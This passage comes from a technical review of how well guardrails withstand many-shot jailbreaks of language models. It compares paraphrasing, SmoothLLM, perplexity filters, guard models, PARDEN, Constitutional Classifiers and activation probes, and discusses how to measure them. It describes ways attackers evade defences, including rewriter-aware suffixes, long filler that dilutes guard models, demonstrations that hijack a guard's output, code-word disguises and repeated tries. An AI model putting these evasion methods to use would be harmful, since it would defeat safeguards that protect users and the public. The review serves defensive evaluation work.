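They also found that as the number of demonstrations grew, the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels. The model had apparently learned the new format from the prompt along with the rudeness. A rewrite that only alters the surface of the conversation could have the same problem, because hundreds of demonstrations give the model many chances to adjust.

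This is indirect evidence about paraphrase, because the wording of the demonstrations stayed the same. But it shows that changing the form of an attack can have no effect on how quickly the model learns from it. The training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, by contrast, changed how the model used the examples and flattened the curve.

### Damaged prompts with 8, 64 and 128 demonstrations

The 50-request experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that tested reminders and refusals also tested retokenisation and SmoothLLM with five copies. The table gives the plain attack's success rate as judged by a model.

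| Defence | 8 demonstrations | 64 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 48% | 42% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 38% | 42% |
| Retokenisation | 6% | 52% | 52% |

SmoothLLM stopped five more attacks than no defence at 64 demonstrations, but no more at 128. Retokenisation did slightly worse than no defence at every length. With so few requests, chance could explain either difference, so the results don't show that retokenisation helps the attacker. They do rule out anything like the near-total protection SmoothLLM gave against suffixes. Ma and colleagues write that both defences weakened the attack at 8 demonstrations, but only SmoothLLM weakened the plain attack at that length, and the difference was a single request.

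With many demonstrations in the prompt, the model gave harmful answers and also copied the damage the defences had done to the text, treating it as part of the pattern to continue. Its answers had spaces inside words under retokenisation, and stray letters and symbols under SmoothLLM.

It also makes the defence harder to measure. Ma and colleagues' second measure counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock phrase of refusal. By that measure, the attack succeeded 100% of the time under retokenisation at all three lengths, although with 8 demonstrations the judge model found only 6% of the replies harmful. The phrase search probably missed refusals with broken words. Robey and colleagues had a similar problem with SmoothLLM. When they changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and some judges counted this as a successful attack.

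*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random character changes with rewrites that preserve meaning, arguing that random changes damage ordinary answers too much for the protection they give. This makes sense against a suffix, which has no meaning to preserve. But rewritten demonstrations would still teach the same lesson in every copy, so the model could easily answer most of the copies wrongly.

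None of the studies discussed here measures how true paraphrase performs as the number of demonstrations grows. Later work still uses the original version as a baseline. *LightDefense* (2025), for example, compares its method with GPT-3.5 paraphrase and retokenisation. But the original results are weak evidence about many-shot attacks, partly because of the 100-token limit. For a 70,000-token prompt, that limit would leave about one token in 700. This would almost certainly stop the attack, but it would also destroy any other long prompt.

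The missing experiment would be simple to run. A tester could rewrite each demonstration without shortening it much, repeat the attack with 8 to 256 demonstrations, and fit C, α and K to the results with and without the rewriting. If the argument above is right, only C should change.

### The rewriter reads the attack too

Even against suffixes, a rewriter protects the model only if the attacker fails to influence the rewriter. Jain and colleagues had access to the weights of a Llama 2 model acting as the rewriter, and found an input that made it reproduce a 10-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder without access to the weights.

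Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, showed that getting past a defence could be easy. In their test, the only forbidden output is the word "purple". Most jailbreak studies have to define harmful output, and a defence may fail because that definition is poor. Here the definition is perfect, so any failure must come from how the defence enforces it.

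The researchers wrote questions likely to elicit the word, such as one about mixing red and blue, and used DPO to train three models of about 7 billion weights to avoid it. On 285 ordinary test questions, the trained models never used the word. When an optimised suffix followed the question, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers then added a step in which ChatGPT paraphrased the prompt. The table shows how often the models avoided the word.

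| Model | Ordinary questions | Suffix attack | Attack aimed at the rewriter too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 99.6% | 18% |

Paraphrasing stopped almost every suffix until the attacker took the rewriter into account. The new prompts included text for the rewriter as well as for the model behind it, so the suffix often came through intact. The attacker had the weights of the three models but not those of the rewriter, ChatGPT, and got past it with ordinary language, without a search. Keeping the rewriter's weights secret therefore gave much less protection than Jain and colleagues had hoped.

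The same study also tested putting four example refusals at the start of the prompt instead of paraphrasing it. Suffixes found without knowledge of these refusals still worked every time on Llama-IT and 98% of the time on Llama-2-chat. None worked on Vicuna, but the defence failed there too once the attacker searched for new suffixes with the refusals in place. Paraphrasing was therefore the better defence against an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use, but neither was reliable against an attacker who did.

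The purple test did not include a many-shot attack, which would make the attacker's task easier in one respect. Demonstrations only have to keep their meaning, which the rewriter is meant to preserve, whereas a suffix has to get through character for character.

A rewriter that receives hundreds of demonstrations might also start to follow them, since it learns from its context like any other language model. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered a single harmless instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and a long run of questions and answers could make that mistake more likely. A defender could protect the rewriter by having it paraphrase each exchange separately, but the main model would still receive all the rewritten exchanges together, including the insults.

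The paraphrasing model could also refuse, as GPT-3.5 did with some of the harmful requests meant for Alpaca. A prompt full of harmful demonstrations contains many examples that could trigger a refusal. But the protection would then come from detecting the attack, so the defender might as well have the model classify the prompt and skip the paraphrase.

### Keeping only the final request

A more drastic rewrite would delete the demonstrations and pass on only the last request. None of these studies tests this, but the main effect should be that the model behaves as it does with no demonstrations.

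As with the suffixes, the model would still comply with some harmful requests after the attack was removed. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 26% of the requests in HarmBench without any demonstrations, counting the best of three attempts. A quarter of the benchmark's requests involve copyrighted text, which most models supply.

Honest users who teach by example would lose most. Suppose a translation agency sends the model 200 approved sentence pairs so that it will use the agency's vocabulary. If the rewriter deletes them, the model will still translate the next sentence, but in its own style. The benefit of harmless examples follows the same kind of power law as the effect of harmful ones, so deleting them would remove a benefit that had grown with each doubling of their number. Anil and colleagues also cite studies in which models kept improving until the prompt held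 a very large number of examples.

Keeping a few demonstrations would be a compromise, but the safe number depends on the behaviour. Five demonstrations failed to make Claude 2.0 comply with harmful requests, while about eight were enough to make most of its replies insulting. A limit of five might prevent harmful compliance but only reduce the insults, and the translation agency would still lose 195 of its 200 examples.

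The rewriter would also have to decide what counts as a demonstration, because the earlier turns in a real conversation are part of the request. If someone asks the assistant about two guitars and then writes "what about the cheaper one?", the last message doesn't make sense on its own. A company that stores its users' conversations can check which replies its own model wrote and delete the rest, but this would also remove the sample replies that developers legitimately invent. If an attacker puts the whole invented conversation inside one user message, there are no separate turns to check, so a model has to read the text to find where the examples begin.

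A rewriter could avoid affecting honest users by deleting only the insulting examples and keeping the harmless ones, but it would then have to be a classifier, because it would need to tell the two apart reliably.

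## Does a separate classifier escape the effect of the demonstrations?

A classifier decides whether to block the attacker's text or the model's reply, without changing the text. An input classifier reads the prompt before the main model answers, an output classifier reads the reply before the user does, and an exchange classifier reads the two together. Most recent classifiers are language models, which can also learn from examples in the text they read, so it matters how much of the attack each one receives.

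### Filters that look for strange text

The perplexity filter, one of the simplest input classifiers, blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a set level, without checking for harm. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and equals e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. The filter can catch gibberish suffixes because they have a higher perplexity than ordinary sentences.

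A filter that flags hard-to-predict text has nothing unusual to detect in a hundred fluent insults. In Ma and colleagues' 50-request test on Llama-3.1-8B, adding the filter did not change the attack's success rate at 8, 64 or 128 demonstrations. A longer attack may even score as more normal, because each demonstration makes the next one easier to predict.

### Llama Guard and PARDEN

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to detect harm directly by labelling text, usually as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, is an early example. Ma and colleagues used a later version, Llama Guard 3, to judge the replies in their attack tests.

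*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) describes a defence that doesn't need a trained guard model. The system shows the main model its own finished reply and asks it to repeat the text. A safety-trained model usually repeats a harmless reply almost word for word but refuses to repeat a harmful one. The system compares the two versions using BLEU, a similarity score from translation research, and blocks the reply if the score is below a threshold.

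They reasoned that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful text, not to classify it. A model also writes one token at a time, so it can start a harmful answer without having considered where the answer will lead, whereas it can read a finished reply as a whole.

Every classifier of this kind has a threshold. Requiring a closer match catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones that the model repeated imperfectly, so a fair comparison holds one of the two error rates fixed. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B, PARDEN wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless replies, compared with 24.8% for asking the model whether a reply was harmful.

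### Rare attacks and common false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 2% is still high for a busy service. With 10 million harmless requests a day, the service would wrongly refuse 200,000 of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, which would add 38,000 refusals a day at the same volume.

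As in the earlier example of the polite assistant, whether that price is reasonable depends on how rare attacks are. Let p be the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests it blocks. The share of blocked requests that really are attacks is then

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack and the classifier catches 95% of them. It would stop 95 attacks a day and refuse about 400 harmless requests for each attack it stopped, so only 0.25% of the blocked requests would be attacks. If attacks were a hundred times as common, it would refuse only four harmless requests for each attack it stopped.

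The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With a count that small, the true daily figure could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 55,000 because of sampling error alone. PARDEN's test used 552 harmless instructions, which is too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.05% from zero.

### The argument for separation

Demonstrations change what the main model writes, but an output classifier that reads only the reply never sees them. The number of demonstrations, n, can affect its decision only by changing the reply. Let a(n) be the attack's success rate without the classifier and m the share of harmful replies that the classifier misses. With the classifier in place, the success rate is

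a(n) × m

If m is 5% and doesn't depend on n, the classifier would cap the attack's success rate at 5%, however long the attack gets, instead of only delaying its success. For deception on Claude 2.0, the success rate would fall from 18% to 0.9% with 32 demonstrations, and from 73% to 3.7% with 205.

PARDEN illustrates the principle well because its checker has the same weights as the model that the attack fooled and differs mainly in its input. However, Zhang and colleagues collected their harmful replies with optimised suffixes and injected instructions, not long runs of demonstrations, so their results support the principle only indirectly.

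The argument can fail in two ways. First, the demonstrations might change the form of the reply, so that m rises with n. Ma and colleagues saw something like this by accident, when Llama copied the stray symbols that SmoothLLM had introduced into the prompt. Second, the classifier might have to read the prompt, so a language model would again be processing the demonstrations.

### What long prompts do to guard models

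Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested guard models on long inputs. They hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The table gives the share of harmful inputs caught by each guard, for some of the guards tested.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% |
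| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 69% |

Detection fell by an average of 50 points across the 15 guard configurations, while the share of harmless inputs they correctly passed fell by only about one point. Most of the guards were therefore becoming more permissive rather than answering at random. Detection also fell when conversations, code or Chinese text replaced the English filler.

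According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. If the system cuts longer inputs to fit, the rest never reaches the guard.

The guards in the table did read the long text, so Chen, Wu and Hu looked for another explanation. In a second test, they filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Average detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as the harmful passage made up a shrinking share of the input. Measurements inside six of the guards supported this explanation. Attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the filler grew.

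When Chen, Wu and Hu gave the six guards many-shot prompts, average detection fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% in the longest group, which reached 58,000 words, roughly the length of Anil and colleagues' prompts with 256 demonstrations. Dilution should explain little of this drop, since nearly all of a many-shot prompt is harmful. Some guards may handle text beyond 32,768 words badly whatever it contains, and the results for repeated passages stop at that length.

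The guards behind this average also differed widely. Over all lengths, Qwen3Guard caught all 320 prompts and PolyGuard missed just one. Since the average in the longest group was only 39.4%, the other four must have caught only about one in ten of the prompts there. Guard models can therefore catch long many-shot prompts, but success depends heavily on the choice of guard.

### A guard that copied the demonstrations

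YuFeng-XGuard, one of those four guards, caught only 10.6% of the many-shot prompts because 88.1% of its answers didn't follow the required format. Chen, Wu and Hu attribute the formatting failures to the demonstrations, which had hijacked the guard's output. The guard seems to have continued the pattern in the text it was supposed to judge.

This is the most direct evidence that demonstrations can influence a separate classifier as they do the main model. The result isn't very surprising, because developers also use examples to show classifiers what to do. Sharma and colleagues found that adding labelled examples to the prompt of an ordinary Claude model generally made it a better classifier. Examples in the text under review can compete with the developer's.

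The damage depends on how the system treats an unreadable answer. The *LongGuard* test counted it as a miss. If the system had blocked the prompt instead, the guard would have stopped nearly 99% of these attacks. On ordinary inputs of 32,768 words, YuFeng-XGuard gave an unreadable answer less than 0.2% of the time, so this rule would have blocked few of them. It would block far more with WildGuard, which gave no readable answer to 40% of inputs at that length.

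### Splitting the prompt into pieces

A defender can also avoid long inputs by splitting the prompt into pieces, checking each one separately and blocking the prompt if any piece looks harmful. In Chen, Wu and Hu's tests, this raised detection of the many-shot prompts to 100% for all six guards.

Splitting the input so that the guard checks each demonstration separately makes attacks with more demonstrations easier to catch. If the guard has an independent 10% chance of detecting each insulting exchange, it catches 57% of attacks with 8 demonstrations and 99.9% of attacks with 64. This works only if each demonstration looks bad by itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes attacks that spread a harmful request over a long text so that every part looks safe, and checking the parts separately won't reliably find them.

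Each piece is also another chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it flags a prompt of N pieces with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is 1%, a harmless prompt of 64 pieces has a 47% chance of being refused. In the *LongGuard* tests, the false alarm rate rose from 14% for a single piece to 35% for 64 pieces of 512 words, and to 75% for 512 pieces of 64 words. These rates would probably be lower on everyday traffic, because the test sets include harmless requests chosen to look harmful. But the filler was Wikipedia passages that several guards had already cleared. Customers' documents have not been screened this way, so false alarms could grow faster with length than they did in these tests.

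Chen, Wu and Hu reduced the problem by basing the size of the pieces on the length of the input and leaving some inputs whole. On a mixture of harmful and harmless texts, this version still raised false alarms from 17% to 29%. An alternative that sharpens the attention of a few selected heads inside the guard raised them only to 22%, but it helped much less against many-shot prompts, where detection rose from 74% to 80%.

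*HaloGuard 1.0* instead uses overlapping windows, which makes a boundary less likely to split a harmful passage. With 4,096-token windows that advance by 2,048 tokens, a 10,000-token input takes 4 passes. A 70,000-token attack would take 34, and the guard would process about twice as many tokens as the prompt contains. This check runs separately from the live one, so it is better suited to finding abuse than to preventing it.

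### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on most forbidden requests in a domain. They started with a constitution, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as something to block and explaining school chemistry as something to allow.

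A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for each category. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak methods. They then fine-tuned two Claude models on the results, one to classify inputs and the other to classify outputs. Adding the examples written from the list of permitted subjects improved detection by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms.

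The output classifier doesn't wait for the end of the reply. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate crosses the threshold. During training, the estimate after token t was

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

where z_t is the raw score at that token and σ converts it into a probability. The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first every token contributed to the learning, which kept it stable. By the end, the estimate was the highest score so far, which matches how the system works, since it can't restart a reply it has stopped. Sometimes the stop comes too late. In a test of 10,000 replies to attacks, 1.17% had already revealed something harmful by then.

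The paper describes two main systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Test | Attacks by people, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Automated attacks of kinds not used in training |
| Result | No attack answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model | Success rate fell from 86% to less than 5% |
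| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 points more than without the classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | Not the aim of this version | 23.7% |

The 3,000 hours of attacks are therefore evidence about a system that would have refused 4.4 million of 10 million daily requests. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and paid out $95,000 in total. The best single report contained fully detailed answers to five of the ten questions. Many of the more successful attackers exploited the grading, either by rewording a question so innocently that it lost much of its harmful meaning, or by getting very long replies that happened to match the answer key.

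The later system's low refusal rate also depended on guarding against only one narrow subject. With the prototype's wider constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Users with a professional interest in the guarded subject would notice the classifiers most. On graduate-level chemistry questions, the chemical-weapons system gave false alarms 26% of the time.

### When a reply makes sense only with its prompt

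Suppose a user and the polite assistant agree early in a conversation that "lovely" will mean "stupid". The assistant then replies, "What a lovely question." An output classifier that reads only this reply has no basis for blocking it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had defeated the earlier design with disguises of this general kind, and by scattering a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. Such disguises can also confuse the main model. On a test of hard science questions, one of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

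Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then follows the reply as the model writes it. They later reduced the compute this needed with a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The table compares four systems under attack by paid testers. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

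| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cascade with a probe as its first stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

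The last system needs far less computing than the first. If the first added about as much as the 2025 one, the last would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the main model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. At 10 million requests a day, refusals would fall from 7,300 to 5,000.

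The improvement in security is harder to judge. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty and questions changed between tests. No paid tester found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got all the questions answered in comparable detail, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

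An exchange classifier can use the prompt to interpret "lovely", but it also reads every demonstration in a many-shot attack, a drawback that these tests don't measure. It loses the protection of not reading them and depends on its training to judge the demonstrations without continuing them. Anthropic's classifiers may well do this, as Qwen3Guard did, but the *LongGuard* results show that a developer can't assume it.

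### Probes that read the main model's activations

The cheapest system in the table begins with a linear probe, a small formula that reads the activations the main model has already computed. At each token, it calculates

probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

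A probe that scores single tokens would raise too many false alarms, since one odd score could stop a harmless reply. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. A harmful exchange may begin with harmless text, and without this weighting, training would push the probe to score that text as harmful too.

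The best probe let through about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a set of about 7,000 from earlier attacks by people, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier, and the system then decides the outcome from a weighted sum of their scores. This system had the 0.05% refusal rate during a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

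The probe is the least separate of these classifiers from the main model. In the SafeEnd study, harmful demonstrations made a request's activations look more like those of a harmless request, and a probe reads only activations. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and continues through the reply, so it may detect signs of harm that the study's two-dimensional map missed. But if the demonstrations do shift what the probe measures, a longer attack could weaken both the main model and the first-stage check. The separate classifier in the second stage would help little, because it receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on.

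### Tests against a growing number of demonstrations

Of the classifiers discussed here, only the perplexity filter has published attack success rates at several numbers of demonstrations, and it had no effect at any of them. The guard models have similar results, but these are detection rates for many-shot prompts of different lengths.

Sharma and colleagues state that their output classifier mitigates many-shot attacks, and they took some of their automated attacks from the study by Anil and colleagues. However, the success rate of less than 5% covers all kinds of attack, so we can't tell from it what m is for many-shot attacks or whether m rises with n. None of the successful attacks on the prototype were many-shot, but the attackers could choose their own methods and may have seen little point in a long prompt that an input classifier would read.

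The later tests provide even less evidence about length. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers, they limited the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, less than a third the length of Anil and colleagues' longest prompts. Their main results for the complete systems don't separate attacks by the number of demonstrations either. The largest gap in the evidence therefore concerns the exchange classifiers and probes, which are the most accurate designs here and require the least compute, but are also the ones that the demonstrations can affect.

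## How should a guardrail be tested, and what happens when the attacker adapts?

Researchers have tested most of these guardrails at only a few attack lengths, and against attackers who didn't know what defence they faced. Studies also count success in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They found that published studies often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. Before comparing two rates, a tester has to check that both were measured with the same kind of attacker, the same attacker resources and the same definition of success.

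### Measuring the whole curve

A test against many-shot attacks should start with no demonstrations, then add some and keep doubling their number until the context window is full. A test that stops early can miss an attack that only begins to work with more demonstrations. Testing only the longest prompts can miss the attack's peak. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attack was strongest at 64 demonstrations and slightly weaker at 128. Because each prompt is twice as long as the one before, the full series uses only about twice as many tokens as the longest prompt alone. The tester should also run each length with harmless filler in place of the demonstrations, to separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of length.

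At each length, the tester should record the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply as well as the success rate, because the negative log-likelihood can fall before any attack succeeds. Likelihoods describe only the main model, so they don't change when a separate classifier blocks the reply. They also aren't always available. Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of their study because the company didn't provide likelihoods. A tester who can't get them can instead send the same prompt many times and count how often it works. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this share the prompt's elicitation probability, and found many prompts with a probability above zero but below 1%.

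A guardrail that refused every long prompt would pass all these tests, so at each length the tester also needs harmless prompts, to measure over-refusal, and prompts with useful demonstrations, such as translated sentences, to check that the model still learns from them. Harmless in-context learning also follows a power law, so the tester can compare its curve directly with the attack's. A good guardrail would flatten the curve for insults without flattening the one for translations.

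How much loss of answer quality to accept from a defence is a matter of judgement. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares combinations of defences, considered rejecting any combination that made answers more than 10% worse. It dropped the idea because its test of answer quality, AlpacaEval, gives only relative scores, which make a fixed limit hard to justify.

### How many requests are enough?

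If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 200 attacks the limit is 1.5%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks.)

Showing that one guardrail is better than another takes many requests. A tester needs about 1,500 for each guardrail to distinguish reliably between success rates of 45% and 40%, or somewhat fewer if both guardrails face the same requests. AdvBench has 520 requests and HarmBench has 400. Differences of a few points between defences on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence, and the same differences on a 50-request subset are even weaker evidence.

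### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Ma and colleagues scored every reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a judge model. The table shows the results for the plain attack on Qwen-2.5-7B, using AdvBench.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 16% | 39% | 44% | 46% | 42% | 35% |
| Judged harmful | 0.4% | 3% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 11% |

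At 128 demonstrations, the phrase count gives 34.6% and the judge gives 11.0%. Ma and colleagues read the replies and found that Qwen often gave a harmless, loosely related answer without saying that it was refusing. Between 32 and 128 demonstrations, the phrase count falls by a quarter while the judge's figure rises slightly, so a tester who relied on phrases would conclude that longer attacks are less dangerous.

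Phrase counts can also understate how often attacks succeed. On GLM-4-9B with 8 demonstrations, the success rate was 25% by the phrase count and 34% by the judge, perhaps because some harmful replies also contained an apology. Under retokenisation with 128 demonstrations, the gap was larger and in the opposite direction, at 100% by the phrase count and 52% by the judge.

Judge models make mistakes as well. If a judge recognises a share t of the successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the success rate it reports will on average be

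t × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

When a guardrail is strong, the judge's false positive rate, f, matters most. If 2% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate, t, of 95% and an f of 2%, the reported success rate would be 3.9%, and about half of those successes would be false. A tester who has measured t and f on hand-labelled replies can correct the reported rate by subtracting f and dividing the result by t − f. But a guardrail can change the judge's errors by changing how replies look, as retokenisation did, so the tester needs labelled replies for each guardrail, and ideally for short and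 long attacks separately.

### Requests that inflate the score

A benchmark can also make a model look unsafe by including requests that the model has no strong reason to refuse, such as the copyright requests that make up a quarter of HarmBench. If all of these succeeded, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining requests would be about 1% with no demonstrations and 24% with 64, compared with 26% and 43% on the full benchmark. Excluding the copyright requests would therefore lower both success rates but raise the increase due to the demonstrations from 17 to about 23 percentage points.

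Copyright requests don't explain every difference between benchmarks. With 32 demonstrations, Qwen-2.5-7B's rate was 51% on HarmBench and 9% on AdvBench. Removing the copyright requests in the same way would still leave the HarmBench rate at about 34%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in another set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model may explain under any reasonable reading of the companies' rules. They judged that answering the ten requests labelled as political would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and wouldn't in two. The simplest safeguard is to run every request without the attack and read the ones that succeed.

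### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attacker whose prompt fails can send it again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A guardrail that does very well in a test with one attempt per request may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

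The formula applies to a single request, and using it with an average success rate over many requests can be badly misleading. The table covers four invented sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 2% on the first try, and gives the share of requests on which at least one try succeeds.

| How the requests differ | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
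| Chances vary widely, with many close to zero | 2% | 15% | 46% | 72% |
| One in five has a 10% chance, the rest none | 2% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| One in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Real models mostly resemble the second row. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed repeated attacks on several commercial models using 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. But minus the logarithm of the average success rate shrank only as a power law in the number of tries, because a few requests with tiny chances of success slowed this decline. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the tries allowed.

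This makes it possible to predict the effect of many tries from a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the formula

success at N tries = 1 − (1 − success at n tries) × (n/N)^b

where b depends on how many requests have chances close to zero. In the second row of the table, b is 0.3, so ten times as many tries roughly halves the share of requests that are still unbroken. Feng and colleagues' predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100, were wrong by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

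They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Guardrail rankings could presumably change in the same way. A guardrail that makes attacks always fail on half the requests and one that halves their chance of success on every request would get the same score in a one-try test, but the first would be much better after 100 tries.

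Studies that allow different numbers of tries are therefore hard to compare. Ma and colleagues count the best of three tries for each request, each with different demonstrations. Their 45% for Llama-3.1-8B with 64 demonstrations could correspond to a one-try rate anywhere from 18%, if every request was equally vulnerable, to 45%, if the same requests succeeded each time.

A fair test also needs a baseline with the same number of tries but no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 requests described above 50 times, at a setting that makes its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with a similar number of tries. Some of the 160 requests are harmless, so 83% overstates the danger, but the same requests also inflate the jailbreak's 88%.

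A one-try test can also overstate how well a limit on prompt length works. Claude 2.0 complied with 18% of requests about deception after 32 demonstrations and 51% after 128, so a cap at 32 seems to prevent most successful attacks when the attacker tries only once. But four tries with 32 demonstrations use about as many tokens as one with 128. If the tries were independent and every request equally vulnerable, at least one of the four would succeed 55% of the time.

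In practice, an attacker's tries are not independent. If a classifier always gives the same prompt the same score, resending a blocked prompt won't get it through. The company can also notice a run of suspicious prompts and suspend the account. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can make the next try more likely to work.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues note that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. A prompt too rare to appear in a test may therefore still occur every day in use.

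They therefore measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power law in the number of prompts. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the most dangerous of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The negative logarithm has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would work about 13% of the time.

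Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000. In tests with requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to show whether a problem is likely, but not to set a precise limit. The forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test. They also assume that future prompts will be of the same kind as the test prompts, which is false if an attacker changes tactics.

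### The lesson from image classifiers

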